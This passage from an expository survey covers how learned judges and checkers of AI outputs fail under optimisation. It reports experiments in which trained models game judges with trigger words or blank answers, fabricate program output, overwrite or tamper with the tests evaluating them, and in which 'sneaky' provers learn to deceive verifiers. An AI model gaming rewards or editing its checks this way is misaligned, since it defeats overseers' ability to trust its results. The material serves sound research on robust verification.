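Balcan and colleagues therefore use the expert only during training. The verifier trains on arguments from one fixed prover. Afterwards, the prover proposes a step, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and the prover tries again if the step is rejected. A prover that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step argument with probability about one in a million on its own, but a perfect step-by-step verifier would let it finish after about 40 proposals. If the prover keeps failing at some step, the system answers "I don't know". The paper bounds how often the system outputs a faulty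 argument, but this guarantee again applies only to new problems from D and to the prover used in training.

The verifier must also learn from its own mistakes, not from recordings of a perfect verifier. The proof uses a prover that behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a good step, and then often proposes one particular bad step. A perfect verifier never rejects a good step, so the bad step almost never appears in its recordings. A verifier trained on them will eventually reject a good step, encounter the unfamiliar bad step, and may well accept it.

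### Test sets that wear out

Developers who tune a judge against a test set are in the prover's position, because they choose each version after seeing how the last one scored. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much this can distort a score. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. They used half the points for training and half for testing, and kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves. A classifier built from the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training half scored over 63% on the test set, because the attributes' slight chance correlations with the test labels added up.

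For any classifier chosen in advance, the score on a large test set is very probably close to the true accuracy. This no longer follows if the choice depends on the test set. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), the test set must grow only in proportion to log m to answer m questions that the analyst fixed in advance, but in proportion to m if each question may depend on earlier answers and the analyst sees exact averages.

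The 2015 paper gives a simple bound on the effect of reusing a test set. Developers who have received k yes-or-no answers from the set can have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ different judges, so the chance of a misleading test result grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. After 20 answers, they are in the same position as a learner choosing among 2²⁰ candidates, and 460 cases without an error no longer support the 1% bound, though 1,850 do.

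Another remedy is to reveal less about the test set. Dwork and colleagues propose that developers query it only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the training and test scores are close, Thresholdout reports only that they are close. When they differ, it returns the test score with some random noise. Developers can then use the test set to answer a number of questions exponential in its size, as long as they don't overfit too often. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout correctly reported that the classifier was no better than chance, to within its tolerance of four percentage points.

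These methods keep an estimate of accuracy on D honest. They give no protection against provers whose arguments come from somewhere else.

### Fixed random choices

Computer scientists have studied the prover's side of the problem in data structures that use random choices to save memory. A *Bloom filter* stores a set in compressed form. It always answers yes for a member of the set, and for any given non-member it answers yes with probability at most ε over the random choices it makes once, during setup. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) calls these two conditions completeness and soundness.

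Their example is an email system that uses a Bloom filter to store a list of approved senders. A spammer can open accounts, send messages to a mailbox of their own and see which ones the system marks as spam. After a short sequence of tests, the spammer may be able to predict many other addresses that the filter wrongly approves. The bound ε is correct for any address chosen in advance, but it doesn't cover addresses chosen using the filter's answers.

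Naor and Yogev show that this filter, like any Bloom filter, can withstand an efficient attacker if the system first scrambles every address with a secret key, which takes hardly any extra memory. They also prove that any such defense must rely on some cryptographic assumption. If *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, don't exist, attackers can defeat every filter that is much smaller than the full list. Scrambling stops the spammer from predicting new false positives, but at ε = 1% the spammer can still find one by opening about a hundred accounts.

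No such repair exists for *linear sketches*, which compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one by taking random combinations of its entries, and are used to estimate quantities such as the length of a vector. In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) distinguish sketches that work "for each" input, with high probability over the random choices, from sketches that work "for all" inputs at once. The "for each" kind can be much smaller, but they give an attack that defeats every linear sketch for estimating length unless it stores nearly as many numbers as the original vector.

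Their attacker sees only the sketch's answers. It submits random vectors and keeps those the sketch classifies as long. These vectors lie slightly more than average in the directions the sketch measures, so the attacker can combine many of them to work out nearly all of those directions. It can then choose long vectors for which the sketch's measurements are close to zero. The attack takes a modest number of queries and works even if the sketch can do unlimited computation on its stored data.

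Keeping several sketches protects against a limited number of adaptive queries. For sketches that count distinct items, *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a 2020 method that combines the answers of about √t independent copies to withstand t adaptive queries. A million queries would take about a thousand copies.

A trained judge is like a Bloom filter or a sketch because its weights stay the same from one query to the next, so every verdict reveals something about them. The sum-check verifier instead draws new random numbers each time. The theorems about filters and sketches show that a verifier can be right on each fixed input with high probability and still fail on inputs that someone chose after seeing its earlier verdicts, though they don't prove that any particular neural network will fail.

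### Declining to decide

A judge can avoid some errors by abstaining on hard cases and passing them to a person. *Conformal* methods use labelled examples to decide when the judge should abstain. Suppose the judge gives each argument a score, and its developers have the scores of 999 false arguments. They let the judge accept a new argument only if it scores above the tenth highest of these. If a new false argument comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the judge accepts it with probability 1%.

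This works for any judge, however bad, because the judge's quality affects only how many true claims it accepts. But the method assumes that the new argument is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. A prover who writes 200 false arguments and submits the one with the highest score breaks this assumption. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about two recent methods that turn an evaluator's scores into release decisions or alarms. Both methods need labelled or reference data for calibration, so their guarantees depend on how well those data match actual use.

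The learner in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) does not need this match. It gets labelled training examples from a distribution P, plus a batch of unlabelled test inputs that an adversary may have chosen with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the algorithm. The learner looks for rules that fit the training data but disagree with each other on the test inputs, and abstains where they disagree. It makes few errors on the batch and rarely abstains on ordinary inputs from P. According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), the error rate is roughly √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complicated the possible rules are. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1%.

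*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that a learner facing arbitrary test inputs must be able both to abstain and to see those inputs before it decides. If it couldn't abstain, it would have to guess about inputs unlike anything in its training data, and it needs to see the test inputs to tell which disagreements between rules matter.

The guarantee still covers an average over the batch, so a 1% error rate on 10,000 submissions allows 100 mistakes, and an adversary may need only one. It also assumes that the correct rule belongs to the class of limited complexity. Finally, it requires a complete batch, which a judge that answers each submission as it arrives never has. If a prover revises an argument after seeing a verdict, the revision belongs to a new batch.

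## What have experiments found when provers optimise against learned judges?

A prover that revises its argument after every verdict can find the cases that a learned verifier gets wrong, and reinforcement learning automates this search. The prover is the model being trained, and its reward for an answer depends on how the verifier's score of 0 or 1 compares with the average score of the prover's other answers to the same question. After a few hundred rounds, the prover's answers may look nothing like those used to test the verifier.

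In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that when a model is trained for long enough against a reward model, an earlier form of learned judge, its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Many developers have since moved to yes-or-no verdicts that they expected to be harder to game, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a program against tests. For subjects without simple answer keys, they started using language models to give the verdicts. *Checking the Checkers*, Savyasachi Gupta and Aniruddha Joshi's survey of 58 studies of errors in such verifiers, concludes that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the prover can learn to cause the error.

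### Random errors and errors a prover can trigger

A verifier's errors are *random* if every wrong answer has the same chance of passing and every right answer has the same chance of failing. They are *systematic* if those chances depend on something in the question or answer, such as the answer's format or a particular word. A prover can learn to produce the feature that triggers a systematic error, but it can't influence random errors, just as it can't influence the coin tosses in an interactive proof.

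Suppose a verifier with random errors accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones. A right answer earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − a − r,

or one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has J = 0.5. It makes many mistakes, but a right answer still earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so training still favours right answers. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below zero wrong answers earn more.

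Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a simplified model of training. In that model, wrong answers eventually die out if J is positive, however noisy the verdicts are, and take over if J is negative. They then trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs while randomly corrupting the verdicts. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

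They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier, but their formulas imply a longer delay near the end. With a perfect verifier, ten times as many steps eventually cut the share of wrong answers a hundredfold. If the verifier rejects some right answers at random, the same cut takes a hundred times as many steps. A training run of fixed length can therefore finish well below the accuracy it would eventually have reached.

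In most experiments, provers tolerate random errors. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% with correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the verdicts flipped (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and random flips reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. So a positive J is a good sign, but a developer can't use it to predict how much accuracy a particular run will lose.

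### Planted errors in an exact verifier

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on a task where they could check every answer exactly, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. For each run, they planted a different error in a correct verifier. A run lasted 500 steps with 256 answers per step, and afterwards the prover made 16 attempts at each of 500 new questions. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were right.

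| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
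| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the two models got 20.6% and 16.2% right. Random errors lowered Qwen's accuracy by at most 3.4 points, even when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers, and lowered OLMo's by up to 13.5 points. False acceptances that a prover could trigger lowered accuracy far more, and the programming word left both models much worse than before training.

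The formula for J can't predict that collapse, because this verifier never rejected a right answer, so r was 0 and J could not fall below zero. The formula fails because it treats all wrong answers alike. Early in training, an ordinary attempt by Qwen was right about one time in five and so earned about 0.2 on average, while an answer containing the trigger word always earned 1.

Rewarding the word also changed the rest of the solution. The programming word tends to come with answers written as code, and the models learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. The polite word tends to come before an ordinary worked solution, so rewarding it did less harm. Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation by training OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The outcome depended mostly on how often the phrase appeared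 in the model's answers before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with bad answers and to a plateau if they went with good ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers died out.

Training plateaued when the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one. Its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so almost every answer earned the same reward, whether or not it was correct.

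Egashira and colleagues also halved the width of the accepted region by allowing near misses on only one side of the right answer. This verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and so had a lower error rate at the start of training. It still produced worse provers, especially with OLMo, probably because it rewarded a habit of guessing too high or too low. Choosing the verifier with the lower measured false acceptance rate would therefore have led to worse provers.

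False rejections were much less harmful, even when they were systematic. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and it also kept improving.

Provers had less incentive to use a trigger that worked only some of the time. When the programming word succeeded 80% of the time, training slowed but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the provers stopped using it. This makes sense if the model improves quickly at the real task, since a trick that works half the time is worse than answering honestly once honest answers are right more than half the time. On hard tasks, where honest answers seldom succeed, provers could keep using such a trick for much longer.

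Using the correct verifier on every tenth step was enough to repair most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the provers usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

The pattern held with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. The study shows clearly how exploitation works, but the experimenters chose the triggers and used a single arithmetic task. Other researchers have trained provers against real judges to find out whether the provers discover weaknesses that nobody planted.

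### Training against real judges

Language-model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J was about 0.5. A prover could learn from this judge if its errors were random, but Zhao and colleagues found that some judges often accept responses that contain only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and GPT-o1 6.0%. When the researchers trained a prover against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the prover's outputs became one such phrase.

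*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports the most informative set of repeated trials. The prover was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and the judge was Qwen3-30B, which could see the reference answer. Each run had 500 steps on 500 competition maths problems and produced 8,000 answers. The prover had no hints about the judge's weaknesses. In 5 of 10 runs the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers, which Li and colleagues count as a collapse. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 3 of 10 runs collapsed. Across both problem sets, 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were blank.

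"Collapse" has a milder meaning here than in the arithmetic experiments. The threshold of 200 is 2.5% of a run's answers, and the average of 655 wrong acceptances per run on the competition problems comes largely from a few very bad runs. The prover was also weak throughout, with about 15% of its answers correct by a rough automatic measure. Still, all ten runs used the same prover, judge and problems, and five collapsed, so a single successful run would have been weak evidence about this judge.

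In runs with other models, the outcome depended on the pairing of prover and judge. A 7-billion-parameter prover got 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers past the same judge in three runs, all below the threshold. It could solve more of the problems, so it had less to gain from the judge's mistakes. After Li and colleagues trained the judge further on examples that had fooled it, none of the ten runs on either set of problems collapsed.

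Li and colleagues had also tested each judge on a fixed collection of deceptive answers, but the results for two specialised judges were the reverse of what happened in training. On three of the four sets of problems, at least one of the deceptive answers fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of questions. The corresponding figure for General-Verifier was below 4% on every set. But when they used Omni-Judge to train the small prover, the prover never found the weakness and training did not collapse. With General-Verifier, all five runs collapsed. It had a weakness that the collection didn't cover. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge would make up an answer and approve it.

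Other runs went wrong more gradually. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge, fine-tuned for checking maths, whose verdicts stopped tracking the truth near step 450 of training. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter prover with rewards from a model that scored individual reasoning steps, and the prover's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. Tiwari and colleagues trained a prover against a similar step-scoring model, then rephrased its answers without changing their content. This removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what the prover had learned was a style that the scoring model rewarded.

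Judges that grade open-ended writing against a list of criteria have the same problem. Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in such judges. Provers exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A developer who stopped training after 60 steps would have seen no exploitation.

### Better provers make mistakes that are harder to catch

A judge's error rate can also rise when the prover isn't exploiting any particular weakness. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems in maths, general knowledge and logic without seeing the reference answers. As a judge of maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The same trend appeared for nearly every judge in all three subjects.

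Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, which judges detect. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer as the models writing them got stronger.

Suppose a judge accepts every right answer. If a weak prover is right half the time and the judge accepts 32% of its wrong answers, about 76% of the accepted answers are right, up from 50% without the judge. If a strong prover is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 83% of its wrong answers, that share rises only from 90% to about 92%.

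This comparison was between models, so it doesn't directly show what happens during one model's training. But training is supposed to make a prover stronger, so an error rate measured on the starting model may be much too low for the finished one. A study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which *Checking the Checkers* also covers, followed provers through training. Among the medical criteria that a weak judge newly credited to a prover's answers, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge, so the drift isn't inevitable.

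Training against the strong judge had a different problem. Other judges, which compared whole answers without using the criteria, preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The prover may have been getting better at meeting criteria that didn't capture what makes a medical answer good. A perfectly accurate judge wouldn't fix this, because the formal claim is that an answer meets the criteria, while the intended claim is that the answer is good.

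### Programs that check answers

Programs that compare an answer with a key seem much safer than learned judges. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular checkers of maths answers, and more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. They also rejected many right answers, recognising only 78% of them on a harder set of problems. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) gave four checker set-ups the same answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key, and they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the set-up. Since false rejections mostly slow training down, these checkers are a reasonable choice when the right answer is a number.

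But a program that checks exactly can still check the wrong thing. *Checking the Checkers* describes a maths checker that accepts off-by-one answers whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more. Helff and colleagues used puzzles in which the prover should infer a general rule from examples. Their checker only tested whether the prover's output gave the right label for each example, so provers learned to list the labels without finding any rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The gap between the checker's rewards and real success began to open at about step 250, but a check designed to reject such lists kept it near zero.

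Tests for computer programs have similar holes. Rajan ran an automated attacker against a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. On 28.5% of the tasks, it found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. With one attempt per task, the figure was 18.4%. The extra successes came from retrying after a failure, while the tests stayed the same.

Some provers could also edit the checker. Wu and Tang describe one that learned to overwrite the program evaluating its code. It eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In a similar experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests. They then gave six models preliminary training on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of the six began to tamper within 100 steps, and the other four did so little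 or not at all. In these cases, even a checker with perfect rules could give worthless verdicts, because the prover could edit part of the trusted base.

### Verifiers that held up

Many flawed verifiers have trained provers successfully. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment with a widely used set of programming tests whose natural gaps let some wrong programs pass. The gaps raised the prover's training score by 8.37 points but changed its accuracy on separate, stricter tests by only 0.20. The false acceptances were systematic, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, and the prover did not learn to exploit the gaps.

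This result is compatible with Rajan's. His attacker searched each task for a wrong repair that would pass, whereas training can only reinforce what the prover happens to produce. A gap in one task's tests may also be no use on the next task, while a gap that works on every task, like a judge's approval of blank answers, gives training much more to reinforce.

A judge's accuracy still matters. *Checking the Checkers* reports a comparison by Yan and colleagues in which judges with at least 92% accuracy improved a prover, while judges with 81% or less made it worse than when it started. Plesner and colleagues found that a prover trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge levelled off at a reward of 0.704, while one trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871. These studies support using the best judge available. But we can infer little from them about a particular judge, as General-Verifier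 showed, and an accurate judge may add little. One checker classified answers far better than a standard maths program but improved the trained prover by only 0.8 points.

Some repairs have taken little work. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on simulated phone tasks, such as sending messages and changing a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list that people wrote. It checks details such as an email's identifier exactly, and uses a language model only for flexible parts such as the wording of a message.

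When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against the first version of their verifier, the agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complicated code. These messages contained no useful information but confused the language model judge into accepting them. They added one general check on message style, and the exploitation stopped in later experiments.

Froger and colleagues also compared the verifier's verdicts with human verdicts on 450 of the agents' attempts. Of the attempts the verifier accepted, 99% were successful, compared with 53% when the same language model judged whole attempts itself. Restricting the judge to a few narrow questions made a large difference, which is probably the most useful practical lesson from the experiment. But the 450 attempts came from agents that had not trained against the verifier, so the 99% doesn't measure how well it works against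 a prover that has. Froger and colleagues also don't report how long the later training runs were.

Similar repairs have worked elsewhere, though each closed loopholes that somebody had already found. *Checking the Checkers* cites one project that cut the rate at which agents exploited their graders from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success on the tasks, and another that fixed 9 of 11 faulty programming tasks for $3.60.

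### What a run without exploitation can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a narrow range of provers. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. The provers rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several important results rest on a single run or a single pair of prover and judge. No study in the survey examines training with verifiers of long agentic tasks. The provers that rarely exploited their verifiers may just have been bad at finding weaknesses. Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered with its tests even after seeing examples, while Qwen models of about the same size did.

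Some gains in a prover's accuracy may not be evidence of a good verifier. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but the Qwen model may have already been trained on the test problems. When another group gave it the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If random rewards can produce such a gain, a similar gain after training with a noisy judge is weak evidence that the judge was good.

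The small number of runs also limits the conclusions. Li and colleagues did improve their judge, but if each run on competition problems had a 26% chance of collapsing, ten runs would still all avoid collapse about one time in twenty.

Longer training can also uncover weaknesses that a short test misses. Suppose a judge has a flaw that the prover hits by chance once in a million answers. The prover would have less than a 1% chance of hitting it in a run of 8,000 answers, and about a 12% chance in the 128,000 answers of an arithmetic run by Egashira and colleagues. In a run of 100 million answers, it would hit the flaw about a hundred times even if training never reinforced doing so.

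## Does training against adversarial provers make a verifier sound?

Li and colleagues stopped provers from exploiting their judge by training it further on examples that had fooled it. In *adversarial training*, developers repeat this process, training a prover to fool the verifier and then training the verifier on the examples that fooled it. If this ever produced a verifier that no prover could fool, that verifier would be sound. Researchers have proved that the right kind of contest between prover and verifier produces one under certain conditions, but ordinary training doesn't meet those conditions.

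### Payoffs and the order of moves

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a game between two neural networks. Both networks receive a claim. The prover sends a message about it, and the verifier replies with a probability q that the claim is true. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the right answer, while the prover's loss is −log q for every claim. Training to reduce these losses therefore pushes the prover to raise q, which helps the verifier when the claim is true and deceives it when the claim is false. Later versions split these roles between a helpful prover and a *sneaky* one, which is rewarded when the verifier accepts false claims.

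The result depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits first. Suppose half the claims are true and the verifier can't judge any of them unaided. The verifier assigns each claim a probability q of being true, and the prover's loss is −log q. If the prover commits first to a way of choosing messages, the verifier can work out exactly what each message reveals. When the messages reveal nothing, q stays at ½ and the prover loses log 2, or about 0.69, on every claim. If the messages instead move q to 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the prover loses 0.11 and 2.30 respectively, an average of 1.20. Because −log q rises so steeply near zero, revealing any information increases the prover's average loss, so its best strategy is to send noise. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

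If the verifier commits first, the prover looks for the best message against a fixed rule and will exploit any flaw in it, so the verifier does worse. A verifier that anticipates this does best to pick a rule without flaws, and a prover facing such a rule can do no better than to send valid proofs of true claims. The sum-check verifier also commits first, since its whole program is public before the prover chooses a message. Game theorists call the outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium* led by the verifier, meaning that the verifier's rule is the best available, given that the prover will respond as well as possible.

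The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the claim. Otherwise it can choose "always say yes" for a true claim and "always say no" for a false one, without learning to check anything. If both players choose at once, they can get stuck with the prover sending noise because the verifier ignores its messages, and the verifier ignoring the messages because they are noise. Neither can gain by changing alone. Anil and colleagues examined all eight possible orders and found that only two guarantee that every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol. In both, the verifier commits before it sees the claim and before the prover commits.

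### Equilibria that are proof systems

The proof for those two orders assumes that some available verifier is complete and sound. That verifier has zero loss, because the prover can convince it of true claims but not false ones. An unsound verifier has a positive loss once the prover finds a way to fool it, so the verifier player, moving first, will choose a sound verifier.

Zero loss may not be possible, though. Hammond and Adam-Day (*Neural Interactive Proofs*, 2024) call a proof system valid if its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false claims add up to less than 1. Suppose only two verifiers are available. The first errs with probability 1/3 on every claim, even against the best prover. Its worst errors add up to 2/3, so it is valid, and a user could reduce the error by repeating the check with fresh randomness. The second is right about 99% of claims, but the other 1%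 are false claims that it always accepts. Its worst error on false claims is therefore 1, which makes it invalid, but training to minimise average loss will select it because its average loss is lower.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without some of the 2021 game's restrictions, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They fix this by replacing the average case with the worst case. The verifier minimises the sum of its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false ones, while the prover tries to make the error on true claims small and the error on false claims large. If the problem has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form one if and only if they are at an approximate equilibrium led by the verifier. Their game also lets the verifier ask questions over many rounds, so in principle it can cover all of PSPACE, whereas the 2021 game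 allows only a single message, which limits that game to NP.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, prove a similar theorem for a game with a separate *solver* and *translator*. The solver, which is already trained and stays fixed, produces an answer. The translator rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, while a sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. At an equilibrium led by the verifier, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every correct answer from the translator and rejects every argument for a wrong answer.

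This game uses an average loss, yet the theorem guarantees soundness on every problem. This is possible because an average of nonnegative losses is zero only if every loss is zero. The argument therefore fails if the average is small but not zero. The theorem also assumes that the verifier could be a perfect classifier, which is a demanding assumption for a small model meant to check a larger one.

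### What gradient training does instead

Training against adversarial provers guarantees a sound verifier only if the loss reflects the worst claim, the prover finds the best available deception, and training reaches an equilibrium.

Gradient training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss on sampled claims. A false claim that turns up once in a million samples barely affects the weights. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that minimising the average loss is enough for the worst case if two conditions hold: the worst loss on the sample is close to the worst loss overall, and the network with the lowest average loss on the sample also has nearly the lowest worst-case loss. They note that these conditions don't always hold. They also consider adding a third player that picks the hardest claims, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. But this player must be able to produce any claim,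 and somebody must know whether each one is true.

The prover is also a network, usually trained for a few thousand steps against each version of the verifier. It can easily miss a flaw in the verifier that it doesn't come across by chance during training. A verifier can have a low loss because it is sound or because the prover is weak, and the training record doesn't show which.

Finding the equilibrium is also difficult. Each network changes its weights a little at a time in response to the other. Hammond and Adam-Day describe an update that provably converges to a *local* equilibrium, where no small change helps the verifier but a large one might. The exact update requires too much computation for large networks, and their experiments used simpler methods.

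Anil and colleagues dealt with this by freezing the verifier after training and attacking it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it, and they separately searched for the messages that would most increase its confidence. In one task the networks had to decide whether a 10 × 10 image contained a blue plus sign, and the verifier could see only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, or of the most similar-looking patch if there was none, and the verifier learned to look there and decide for itself. The further-trained prover got no false claims accepted, and 99% of the claims accepted in the direct search were true. When a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover faced the same two attacks, none of the claims it accepted were true. This is good evidence on a very small problem, though Anil and colleagues acknowledge that hard-to-find false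 proofs could still exist.

### Helpful and sneaky language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI played the game with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). In each round they trained a small verifier, starting from the same initial weights each time, to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using solutions from all the provers so far. Then they trained one large prover to be helpful or sneaky on instruction.

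After each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the frozen verifier, using three reward schemes, and counted the steps until one found an exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, after the initial round no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a similar prover can predict its mistakes more easily. Attacks therefore took more training steps in the middle of the range. Kirchner and colleagues did not claim more than this, and they say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover, even within one family of models.

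The study also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover had trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became so strange that contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. With the game, their accuracy on helpful solutions rose over the rounds and ended about where it had been before training, although the prover was now much better at maths. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell. That last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it is what we should expect, since the sneaky prover trains to hide its errors from a checker. The method therefore makes the verifier more robust but also trains the prover to deceive more skilfully.

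Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on a harder task, judging whether a Python program met its description. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and measured the share that the verifier got wrong every time, which most of the protocols reduced. This share is closer to a worst-case measure than accuracy is, but it still covers only the test programs and the provers from training.

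In a simpler experiment, the networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. The protocol with one prover and several rounds of questions was nearly perfect, while the single-message game brought no improvement. A good strategy is for the verifier to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, but the verifier can't send messages in the single-message game.

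### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

Training for checkability reduced accuracy in the OpenAI experiment. According to Kim and Lee, the game-trained prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee attribute it to having one model both solve problems and write checkable solutions, so their game splits these jobs between two models.

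Kim and Lee tested this on 1,024 school maths problems, with Llama-2-7b as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. The solver alone got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. The comparison may exaggerate the loss of accuracy in the ordinary game, since they suggest that the ordinary prover might have done better if it could reason before writing its proof.

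The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of problems, so the split removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. The evidence for soundness is much weaker. Sneaky translators needed more steps to find convincing false solutions in the second round than in the first, but they still found them. Kim and Lee ran no study with human checkers and only observe that the translations became shorter and better organised.

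### Merlin against Morgana

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains an image classifier, Arthur, that sees only a small part of each image. A cooperative prover, Merlin, picks the part that best reveals the right class. An adversarial prover, Morgana, picks the part most likely to mislead. Arthur doesn't know which prover sent the part and may answer "Don't know!". The paper reports the share of test images on which Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class, and calls this figure soundness.

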